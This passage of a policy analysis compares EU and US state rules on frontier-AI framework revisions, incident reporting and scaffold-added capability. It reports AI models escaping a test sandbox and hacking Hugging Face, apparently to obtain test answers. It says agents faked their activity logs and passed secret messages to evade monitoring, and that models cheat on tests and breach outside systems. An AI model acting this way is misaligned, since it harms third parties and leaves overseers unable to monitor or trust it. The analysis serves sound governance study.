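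The explanation is plausible, because a hurried test that underestimates a model is worse than a thorough one finished three days late. But doubling the interval was a large response to a three-day delay. Anthropic could have kept the quarterly deadline for a short test and allowed more time for the full one, as the Code now does.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developer's work. The model had not crossed the threshold at which the RSP required such an analysis, but Anthropic had found it increasingly difficult to rule the threshold out with confidence. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had also promised a sabotage report for every later model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The report supplemented the Opus 4.6 system card and was prompted by the arrival of a stronger model rather than a discovery about an old one.

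OpenAI reassessed its model Astra in the summer of 2026, before release. In early August the company thought that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. After further tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that the model had reached that level. With suitable tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance at each step. It was the first model OpenAI had placed at the Critical level. The capability trigger worked as intended, because further evidence changed the classification, which required stricter safeguards.

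In 2025 OpenAI expected to revise its Preparedness Framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, two weeks before the announcement about Astra, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was still rewriting it. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI had also paused some reinforcement learning (RL) training, in one case for two weeks, and was keeping its largest planned RL run on hold.

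The Hugging Face breach was the kind of incident that ought to prompt a reassessment, and OpenAI concluded from it that it could not rely on isolated test environments alone to contain its models. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings. Constantin said the new monitoring requires about 20% more computing power. OpenAI said its new measures were part of a wider tightening and not solely a response to the breach.

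OpenAI also requires a safety review before staff can use a research model, and another before customers can. It has held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its own standards. The timing of these reviews is useful because each comes just before a model reaches more people. But no further stage follows general release, so any new assessment then depends on monitoring, an update or the six-monthly check.

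### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safeguards rather than a missed reassessment, but it shows how a developer's reading of its own framework can be disputed. The Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework required certain safeguards for the model, while OpenAI maintained that it required them only for a model that could also work independently over long periods.

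The text gives each side some support. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment (the danger that the model itself acts harmfully) for large-scale internal use of a model at the High level in cybersecurity, and attaches no condition to this requirement. However, OpenAI describes the risk alongside it as such a model being able to undermine the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. A separate table lists a report on misalignment safeguards for any model at the High or Critical level in long-range autonomy, but only as a "potential response".

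The watchdog's reading is closer to the wording of the requirement. OpenAI's reading is still possible, since a safeguard listed beside a risk is normally meant to address that risk. But if OpenAI wanted the safeguards to be conditional, it could have written the condition into the requirement, and it is hard to see why the public should bear the consequences of its failure to do so.

The same dispute would be harder to bring under SB 53 today. OpenAI has since named the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under that law, and this framework does not include the specific requirement. In it, OpenAI promises only "appropriate" safeguards that keep risks within acceptable levels. California would have to show that the safeguards were inadequate, which is harder than showing that a listed safeguard was missing.

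Wording in the newer framework could also help OpenAI answer the watchdog's later complaint about system cards that omitted risk tiers. OpenAI promises to use the tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory. But it also says it reviews the tiers for each category of risk before accepting the remaining risk, which weakens that defence.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

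A company can change a promise it finds inconvenient, and critics of self-written frameworks expect companies to do this more often once their promises become enforceable. Anthropic's rewritten RSP took effect on 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 did.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if the stronger safeguards for that threshold were in place. If Anthropic could not introduce those safeguards at once, it promised to promptly reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. This commitment did not depend on what other developers did.

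The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic cites a collective action problem, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the field. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

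The argument has some force, because a pause by one company does little for public safety if customers move to a less careful competitor. But it supports an exception better than it supports giving up the general commitment. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has such an exception. OpenAI may lower its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. It must also find that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and remain more protective than that developer. Anthropic could have kept its old promise and added a similar exception.

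Anthropic still commits to delaying development and deployment if it has a clear lead with a "highly capable" model and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if its competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. A model is "highly capable" only if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or if automated research has helped double the pace of AI progress. A model could be very dangerous in cybersecurity or biology without meeting either test. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to.

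On reassessment, the rewrite was in some ways an improvement. Regular Risk Reports must now cover every publicly deployed model, and Anthropic promises to commission an outside check of its compliance with the main procedures about once a year. At least 200 employees must receive each report without redactions, so many people inside the company could challenge a misleading public version. Anthropic (2026) said when announcing the new version that one of its aims was greater transparency and accountability.

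Anthropic's new policy is weaker than the old one in what it requires after a bad result. The old policy required a set of safeguards once a model crossed a threshold. Under the new one, Anthropic could report that a model's risks are high, argue that the benefits justify them, and keep selling it. If the argument depends heavily on what competitors are doing, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve. That is a real check, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance. In the EU, the company would still have to satisfy Measure 4.2 of the Code.

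SB 53 probably did not cause the rewrite. Anthropic had already named a different document as its framework under that law, so loosening the RSP did not in itself relieve it of a legal duty. The division into two documents deserves more criticism than the timing. In December 2025 Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because it would prevent companies from abandoning their commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition grew. Two months later the company openly gave up an important commitment, and the law did not apply because that commitment was in the voluntary document.

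Anthropic's openness about changes to its policy has some value. The company promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect and to record the changes, whereas SB 53 gives developers 30 days to publish a material change to the framework it requires. Anthropic amended the policy four more times by 8 July. Its website has marked-up comparisons for versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not for version 3.0, which made the biggest changes, so readers have to compare that version with the previous one themselves to see exactly what Anthropic gave up.

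California can limit this kind of loosening by deciding how much detail a developer's legal framework must contain. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the early choices that will shape how the state manages these risks for years. If the state accepts a framework that omits the developer's own test for what counts as a substantial modification, other companies will have little reason to include one.

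## Which incidents must be reported, when and with what content

The state laws largely let a developer decide how often to retest a model, but they require it to report "critical safety incidents". The EU requires reports of "serious incidents", a term that covers many more events, probably including a July 2026 break-in that a California official said fell below the state's threshold.

### Serious incidents in the EU

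In Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act, the European Union requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", together with possible corrective measures. Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to:

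- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition refers to systems because the Act also uses it for high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants. Companies that sell those products have a separate reporting duty under Article 73. The European Commission (2025) has drafted guidance on that duty, but the draft expressly excludes model providers' reporting duty.

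Commitment 9 of the Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, gives the details for models. A signatory must report an incident if its model directly or indirectly led to one of these results, or if the signatory suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that it did. Suppose a patient dies after following a model's wrong advice about a drug dose. If the conversation makes a link reasonably likely, the developer has to report the death without waiting for a coroner to confirm the cause.

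Commitment 9 also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and the theft of a model's weights, even if no one was hurt. The Code sets a specific deadline for breaches, which suggests that the drafters considered them reportable in their own right. A signatory could still object that Article 3(49) doesn't mention breaches, and that the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over competing interpretations. However, a breach that exposes personal data may also violate data protection rules, which protect a fundamental right. A careful signatory would therefore report a serious breach even if it caused no other harm.

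Near misses do not require an incident report. If engineers stop an AI agent just before it damages a power station, they have prevented the incident, although the agent may already have committed a serious breach to get that far. A near miss can still be a reason to update the Model Report. If a serious incident happens later, the signatory must also report any patterns in its monitoring that it can reasonably connect to the incident, including data on near misses.

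### Critical safety incidents in the three states

The California Legislature lists four kinds of critical safety incident in SB 53, and New York and Illinois use the same list:

| Kind of incident | Must anyone have suffered harm? |
| --- | --- |
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Yes, apparently on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
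| Loss of control of a frontier model | Yes, death or bodily injury |
| A model's use of deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring | No, but the deception must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk |

A developer does not have to report a model's deception to the state if the deception happens in a test designed to elicit it.

Under SB 53's injury requirement, if a criminal group copies the weights of a model that can plan cyberattacks, the theft is not a critical safety incident until someone is hurt as a result. By then it may be too late to limit the damage. The law's whistleblower provisions use a wider definition that also covers thefts causing only property damage. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it does not extend the developer's duty to report.

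The two approaches give different answers for many ordinary cases:

| Event | The Code | The three states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One patient dies after following a model's wrong advice | Report | No report, unless the death resulted from a loss of control |
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | Report | No report |
| A model carries out a cyberattack without human oversight and causes $2 billion in damage | Report | Report |
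| A model fakes its activity records to avoid monitoring, with no effect outside the company | Probably no report | Report, if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk |

The states are stricter than the Code only in the last case. This kind of deception is a useful warning because it can come before any harm, and the Code would be better if it also required a report.

### When the deadlines start

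| Rules | Event | Deadline for the first report | What starts it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| The Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | As above |
| The Code | Death | 10 days | As above |
| The Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days | As above |
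| California | Any critical safety incident | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois | Any critical safety incident | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |
| All three states | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours | The developer discovers the risk |

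The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances. Weekends presumably count towards these deadlines, since the Code sets them in days but uses business days for the delivery of Model Reports. The two shortest deadlines are for incidents involving infrastructure and cyberattacks, where other organisations may need a warning before the same thing happens to them. The deadline for reporting a death is ten days, perhaps because it takes longer to establish what a model contributed.

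Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) could mislead readers about when the duty to report incidents begins. It lists incident reporting in a sentence that opens with the date 1 January 2028, but under the Illinois law that duty starts a year earlier.

In all three states, the urgent notice goes to whichever authority suits the incident, such as the police. It is required only for an event that is already a critical safety incident, which leaves a serious gap. If a developer learned that thieves had stolen its weights and planned to use them in an attack the next morning, these laws would not require it to call the police, because nobody would have been hurt yet and the 24-hour rule would not apply.

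Suppose on 1 March 2027 an agent built on the flaw-explaining model escapes its user's control and destroys the pumps at a waterworks, injuring two people. On 8 March a customer's records lead the developer to think its model was probably responsible, and on 20 March an investigation confirms it.

| Rules | Latest date for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| The Code | 10 March |
| New York and Illinois | 11 March |
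| California, if the developer discovered the incident on 8 March | 23 March |
| California, if it discovered the incident on 20 March | 4 April |

The date of California's reporting deadline is uncertain because SB 53 doesn't specify how sure a developer must be before it has "discovered" an incident. The company could argue that a suspicion isn't a discovery, while the state could reply that the customer's records were enough to count as one. New York and Illinois avoid most of this dispute by counting from when the developer reasonably believes an incident has occurred.

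All these deadlines depend on what the developer knows, so the Code, unlike the state laws, also requires signatories to search for incidents. They must consider the monitoring methods in Measure 3.5, review sources such as police reports, news, social media and incident databases, and tell users and downstream companies about any direct reporting channels.

### What a report must contain

A first report under the Code has seven parts:

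- when the incident began and ended;
- the harm and who suffered it;
- the chain of events that led to it;
- which model was involved;
- what material exists to show the model's part in it;
- what the company has done or plans to do;
- what it recommends that the authorities do.

A company that doesn't yet have some of this information must say so in the report. It can therefore meet a two-day deadline with an incomplete account, which makes the short deadlines less demanding than they look.

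The company must send an updated report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. In the waterworks example, if the company sent its first report on 10 March, the next would be due by 7 April. If it resolved the incident on 1 June, the final report would be due within 60 days, by 31 July.

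The final report must include a root-cause analysis, which explains why the model acted as it did. The company has to describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. In the waterworks case, the company might find that the agent received a badly worded instruction, that the user had switched off a confirmation step, and that a filter for dangerous commands did not recognise the pump controls. Each cause calls for a different remedy, and an authority could not tell which was needed from the date and the damage alone.

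A company must keep its documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later. According to a recital, companies have to collect information before anything goes wrong because the relevant records are often scattered, and a company may have lost or overwritten them by the time it learns of an incident. The same recital says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, compares this to the notification of data breaches in the EU, where a report doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold.

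The European Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. The template's fields follow the list in Commitment 9. The Commission hoped the template would make reports more consistent, as MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025) noted. act legal says one would expect a clear field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final, which implies that the template lacks one. The omission is minor, but such a field would help officials identify the final report when they receive several on the same incident.

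California requires much less. A report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. New York and Illinois will require the same four items. SB 53 allows developers to amend a report if they learn more later, but it does not require amendments, a root-cause analysis or a final report. Developers and members of the public submit their reports through a confidential portal, which California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) describes on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

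For the waterworks, a Californian report could be three sentences long, and the state might never learn about the filter. But such a short report takes the company almost no effort, which makes it harder to justify a definition of reportable incidents that excludes nearly everything short of injury.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an isolated environment, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The models escaped to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible, including GPT-5.6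 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

A Cal OES official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been killed or injured, and the known financial damage was limited, so only the deception clause could apply. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examined each element of that clause and found each one uncertain.

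SB 53's exception for tests covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself. OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking in a closed environment, so the exception arguably doesn't apply, as Arnold and Llerena also think. KQED overstates the exception when it says that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Another element is whether the models deceived OpenAI. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. According to Mission Local, the research organisation METR reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. A model that fakes its logs is deceiving its developer to undermine monitoring, so the evidence for this element now looks much stronger than when the official spoke. OpenAI may have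 known some of this sooner, since Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI staff had told a security conference in August about agents collaborating through message boards.

The hardest element to satisfy is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena point out that any improvement in a model's abilities increases the possible consequences of its actions, and that this breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. Their doubt is reasonable, but California's list of catastrophic events includes a cyberattack without human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control, and this breach involved both. About 700 agents took part, attacking a real company that nobody had told them to attack. The case for requiring a report is therefore stronger than the official's answer suggests, although a court could still reject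 it.

The Code more clearly required OpenAI to report the incident. OpenAI is a signatory, its models carried out a serious cyberattack, and it knew this by 21 July, so the first report was due by 26 July. It makes little difference that the attack happened during a test, because Commitment 9 covers a model's entire lifecycle, including development before release. OpenAI could argue that the AI Act concerns models on the EU market and that its unreleased model was not on that market, but this argument would not apply to GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on sale there. Commitment 9 also does not limit reports to harm inside the EU.

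New York's law was not yet in force. If it had been, OpenAI would have faced the same doubts about deception, with only 72 hours to resolve them. The law also covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, so a model tested only on servers in California might fall outside it even if it attacked a New York company. The state could argue that an agent giving commands to a computer in New York is partly operating there.

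OpenAI published its own account, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, KQED reported. Neither KQED nor Mission Local mentions a report to the AI Office, but the office would have to keep such a report confidential, so this is only weak evidence that no report was made.

The public account has an important gap. Under the Code, the final report would have to cover any safeguards that failed, but according to Mission Local, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, agreed at OpenAI's request not to investigate how effective its safeguards had been. OpenAI also limited their investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May.

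### Anthropic's test breaches and the Medicare portal

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. Engadget reported three victims. The tests were misconfigured and some dated back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

SB 53 did not cover these breaches either, according to Mission Local. The argument for reporting them in California is weaker than in OpenAI's case. If a setup mistake left the models connected to real computers, the models may have attacked those computers without deceiving anyone at Anthropic. Without deception or injury, the breaches fit none of the four kinds of critical safety incident, however serious they were for the victims.

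Anthropic has signed the Code, so it would have had to report each serious breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If it learned only in July of a breach that happened in April, the five days would have started in July. The Code lets a company combine similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period of the first, so breaches weeks apart would probably need separate reports. Anthropic disclosed all three breaches publicly, but that is not the same as reporting them to the AI Office.

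The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Meta disclosed a similar breakout at about the same time. Meta has not signed the Code, so it did not have to report within a fixed number of days. It still had to report a serious incident without undue delay if its model had systemic risk and fell under the AI Act.

The Medicare portal case raises the separate problem of delay. An AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, in June 2026. The company learned of it in August and the government on 10 September.

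Whether this was a "serious" breach under the Code depends on what the agent could see or change. If it was, and the company was a signatory, the first report was due by 5 September, even if the company only found out on 31 August. The report has to go to the AI Office, so telling the US government would not have satisfied the duty.

In California, access to a portal would not by itself be a critical safety incident, because it injures nobody. If the agent had deceived its developer in a way that met the rest of the clause, a report on 10 September would have been on time only if the company had discovered the incident on 26 August or later. The report would also have had to go to Cal OES. Under New York's 72-hour rule, the latest possible date would have been 3 September. None of these rules would have shortened the period between June and August, when the company apparently did not know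 what its agent had done, and only the Code's duty to search for incidents addresses that period.

### OpenAI's proposed amendment

In August 2026, about a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a post quoted by Engadget, it proposed requiring developers to monitor models "under training or evaluation" for potential serious incidents, which it defined as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also wanted stronger protections against models circumventing a developer's own security.

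The proposal is a notable change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, California's earlier and broader bill. SB 1047 was the bill before the legislature in 2024, though Engadget gives the impression that OpenAI opposed SB 53 that year. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in.

OpenAI's definition would cover the Hugging Face case without any debate about deception or catastrophic risk. Because it uses the word "could", it would also cover near misses, such as a model that obtained a password to another company's database but did not use it. In this respect, the proposal goes further than Commitment 9.

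The proposal is narrow in other respects. The passage Engadget quotes calls for monitoring but doesn't expressly require the developer to report what it finds, so to require reports the legislature would also have to change the definition of a critical safety incident. The proposal covers models in training or evaluation, but not the same conduct by a model that customers already use. The conduct must also threaten confidential information. Mission Local mentions a Reuters report that linked OpenAI to autonomous agents that hijacked a German website in May. If the agents could not reach any private data, OpenAI's own definition would not cover the incident.

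A better amendment would cover any unauthorised access by a frontier model to someone else's computer system, before or after release, and any theft of weights, whether or not it causes injury. Both are relatively easy to identify, and neither requires a company to work out what its model intended.

### Whether broad definitions would produce too many reports

The main objection to widening the law is that the authority would receive more reports than it could read. A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". An emergency office with a few specialists might miss a dangerous case among thousands of trivial ones, and companies might spend time on paperwork instead of repairs.

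Some definitions could produce a very large number of reports, which is a strong objection to them. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If a developer ran 50,000 tests a month and its model tried to cheat in 2% of them, a duty to report every attempt would produce 1,000 reports a month from one company. The EU's definition could also generate large numbers, because it includes indirect harm. Among hundreds of millions of users, some will die after asking a model about their health, and the developer will have to decide in each known case whether a link is reasonably likely.

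The Code reduces the reporting burden by letting signatories combine some reports and adjust the detail to the severity of the incident. Arnold and Llerena go further and suggest that a law could require only a simple notice at first, with a fuller report after the company has dealt with the incident, or only if officials request one. Companies could report less urgent events periodically in anonymous, combined reports. This would suit models' attempts to cheat in tests, since officials mostly need to know whether these are becoming more frequent or sophisticated.

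Arnold and Llerena also propose that reporting should depend on how much an event would change the government's or the public's understanding of risk, for instance because it was unexpected. The aim is sensible, but the test would be hard to apply. A company that had predicted its model would escape could claim that the escape was expected, and an official would struggle to prove otherwise. It would be simpler to list events that an outsider can verify, such as access to another organisation's computers.

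The objection is weak against a list of that kind. The break-ins that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the summer of 2026 would have produced a handful of reports, each only a few lines long under California's rules. Arnold and Llerena are also right that officials often need a report before they can judge how serious an event was. For deception, California currently leaves that judgment to the developer, which must tell the state only if it decides the event demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

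## Capability added by other people's scaffolds

A released model can become more dangerous without causing any incident that its developer would have to report. For example, anyone with access to the model can write and publish a better scaffold for it. How serious this is depends on how much capability a scaffold can add without changing the model's weights.

### Measurements with fixed weights

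Some of the largest differences between scaffolds come from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar puzzle games by playing them. In September 2026 ARC Prize, which runs the test, tried GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, or harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, the model carried forward only the notes it chose to write. With the Provider Adapter, it also kept its hidden reasoning between requests, and the software condensed long conversations so that the model could reuse earlier work.

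These two scores come from different settings for how hard the model reasons, so a comparison at equal settings is fairer:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The model did far better with the adapter and reasoning set to none than without the adapter at the highest reasoning setting. The runs with the adapter were also cheaper at every setting.

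OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar jump for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. The official software had discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long, so the model had to keep working out each game from scratch. OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but ARC Prize's own test of Astra later produced an even larger gap. Both results rely on memory features that OpenAI designed for its own models rather than on an outsider's scaffold, but any customer can switch those features on through OpenAI's API.

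The results for programming are more mixed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, with a standardised scaffold and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own scaffold. Liu and Han's *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) gives reason to be careful with such comparisons, since most run each combination of model and scaffold only once, and ten runs of one unchanged setup on a related test have differed by up to 6 points.

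Liu and Han ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds, then repeated runs without changing anything. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the scaffold typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, as did rerunning the same scaffold. On a larger set, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points between scaffolds in eight of twelve comparisons. Among the other four, the OpenCode scaffold trailed the other two by 8 to 9 points with one model and beat one of them by 14 points with another.

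This is good evidence that switching between competent scaffolds often matters little for ordinary programming. It is weaker evidence about switching from a poor scaffold to a good one, because all three scaffolds were mature products. Liu and Han also cite a study in which the same scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) likewise found that the choice of model matters more than the choice of scaffold. Across its benchmarks, the range of effects between models was 5.2 times the range between scaffolds. But that calculation averages each scaffold's effect across models, and *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that the best scaffold usually depends on both the model and the task. In that study, GPT never got its highest score with Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. An attacker needs only one combination that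 works, and a developer that tests its model only in its own scaffold could miss it.

### Computing power and hacking tasks

The measurements closest to a dangerous capability come from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. For AISI's *More compute, more capability*, researchers varied the number of tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) that a model could use on each task. About 8% of the tasks in a set of hacking exercises were solved only when the budget was 10 million tokens or more.

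AISI also estimated the length of hacking task that the strongest models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased this from roughly 2 hours to 14. A customer who can pay for the tokens can do the same without changing the model's weights.

A model needs some supporting software to make good use of so many tokens. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) combined larger budgets with two simple additions: summaries that replaced the early part of a long conversation, and permission to submit an answer again. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets. The researchers avoided scaffolds tailored to each test, so they describe their results as a lower bound on what such methods can bring out.

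A higher benchmark score doesn't necessarily mean a model has become more dangerous. ARC-AGI-3 consists of puzzle games, and nobody can tell from a 36-point rise there how much better Astra would be at attacking a bank. Tools can also raise a score without adding skill. When Liu and Han gave agents web access in early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models fetched the published fix in 71% of their attempts, so the researchers discarded those runs and cut off access.

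Hacking exercises are more relevant, but they are simplified too. In AISI's tests, the software told the model when it had succeeded. A real attacker often gets similar feedback, such as whether a stolen password works. AISI found that extra computing power helps most where an agent can check its own work, and found no such benefit on HealthBench, a medical test on which every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A scaffold that makes a model much better at breaking into computers may therefore do little to increase other dangers.

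Extra computing power at run time also has limits as a substitute for training. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires about 25 times as much computing power at run time to reach the same performance, and that performance eventually levels off. An outsider can bring an older model closer to the next generation but probably can't make it match the best of its successors.

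### What the Code expects before release

The Code applies to models rather than systems, but in recital 2 of the Safety and Security chapter, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, signatories recognise that their assessments should also cover the system architecture, other software that might incorporate the model, and the computing resources available when it runs, as far as these are reasonably foreseeable. Recitals do not create separate duties, but they help to interpret the measures that do.

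Appendix 3.2 turns this principle into a testing standard. In a full evaluation, a signatory must use state-of-the-art elicitation, for example by adapting the scaffold, tools and computing power. It must at least match two things:

- **The people who might misuse the model.** If the company's risk scenario involves a professional criminal group, its testers must be able to get as much out of the model as that group could.
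- **The expected use of the model.** The tests must use equivalent scaffolds or tools where the company plans or is considering such an integration. The same applies to integrations already in use with similar models, if the company knows of them and can't exclude a similar use of its own model.

The second requirement means that signatories must consider other people's scaffolds when they assess a model before release. If thousands of programmers already run a competitor's model in OpenCode, a signatory with a similar model will find it hard to claim that nobody will try the same with its own. But a signatory only has to consider the integrations it knows about.

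The first requirement depends on scenarios that the signatory writes itself. A company that imagines only a lone amateur has to match a less skilled opponent than one that imagines a government. The requirement to use state-of-the-art techniques limits this freedom because it applies to every scenario. The Code's rules on protecting weights from theft describe an outside group of about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A cautious company could use the same group as a starting point for elicitation, since people with those resources could write a good scaffold.

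No company can test scaffolds that don't exist yet. Measure 4.1 therefore requires signatories to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for capability improvements after the assessment and for the possibility that the tests understated what the model can do. The Model Report must detail the margin, so the AI Office can question it.

Measure 4.1 does not specify how large the margin should be, and AISI's figures show that a company could easily choose one that is too small. Suppose a developer sets a limit that its model must not be able to complete hacking tasks that take a person 8 hours, then tests it with 2.5 million tokens per task. If the model can only complete 2-hour tasks, the developer appears to have a fourfold margin. But if the model improved with more tokens as much as the strongest models AISI tested, a customer who used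 50 million tokens per task could get it to complete tasks of about 14 hours, well over the limit. The developer could avoid most of this problem by testing with 50 million tokens and keeping the margin for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

### When an outsider's scaffold requires an update

After release, the question under Measure 7.6 is whether the scaffold has materially undermined the company's reasons for judging the risk acceptable. The company need not have caused the change. Apart from the conditions the company listed itself, three of the Code's examples could apply.

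A scaffold may have changed the model's affordances, since the Code's list of affordances includes access to tools, computing power and other AI systems, all of which a scaffold can supply. A company could object that an outsider's scaffold changes only the outsider's own system, not the affordances of the model the company sells. That reading is possible, but it would help the company little, because the Code's next example covers changes in the model's "use and/or integrations into AI systems".

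If only forty people have downloaded a new scaffold, a company might argue that the way people use its model has not changed materially. This argument would work for a risk that grows with the number of users, such as mass manipulation, but it is weak for cyberattacks, because a few capable users can do great damage. The Code lists this kind of asymmetry as a feature of systemic risks.

The example about outdated assessments fits scaffolds best, because a public scaffold that doubles a model's score on the company's own exercises suggests that the assessment is materially inaccurate, even if nobody has yet used the scaffold for harm.

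None of these examples automatically requires the developer to update its report. If its safety margin already allowed for a doubled score, a scaffold that doubles the score leaves its justification intact. The developer has a reason to set a wide margin, because it will then have to revise its report less often. A narrow margin takes less work before release, but the developer may then have to respond to every notable new scaffold.

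The duty in Measure 7.6 applies only when the signatory has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification has failed, so a signatory that never hears of a scaffold doesn't breach the measure by failing to respond to it. Similarly, Measure 10.1 requires a signatory to document how its model fits into other systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware".

A signatory may breach Measure 3.5 instead if its monitoring was so limited that it missed something obvious. A scaffold with 50,000 users on a public software repository is easy to find, and searching repositories is one of the methods that signatories must consider. A private scaffold on a criminal's own computer is much harder to find, especially if the criminal runs downloaded weights.

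### "Combination with other software" in the state laws

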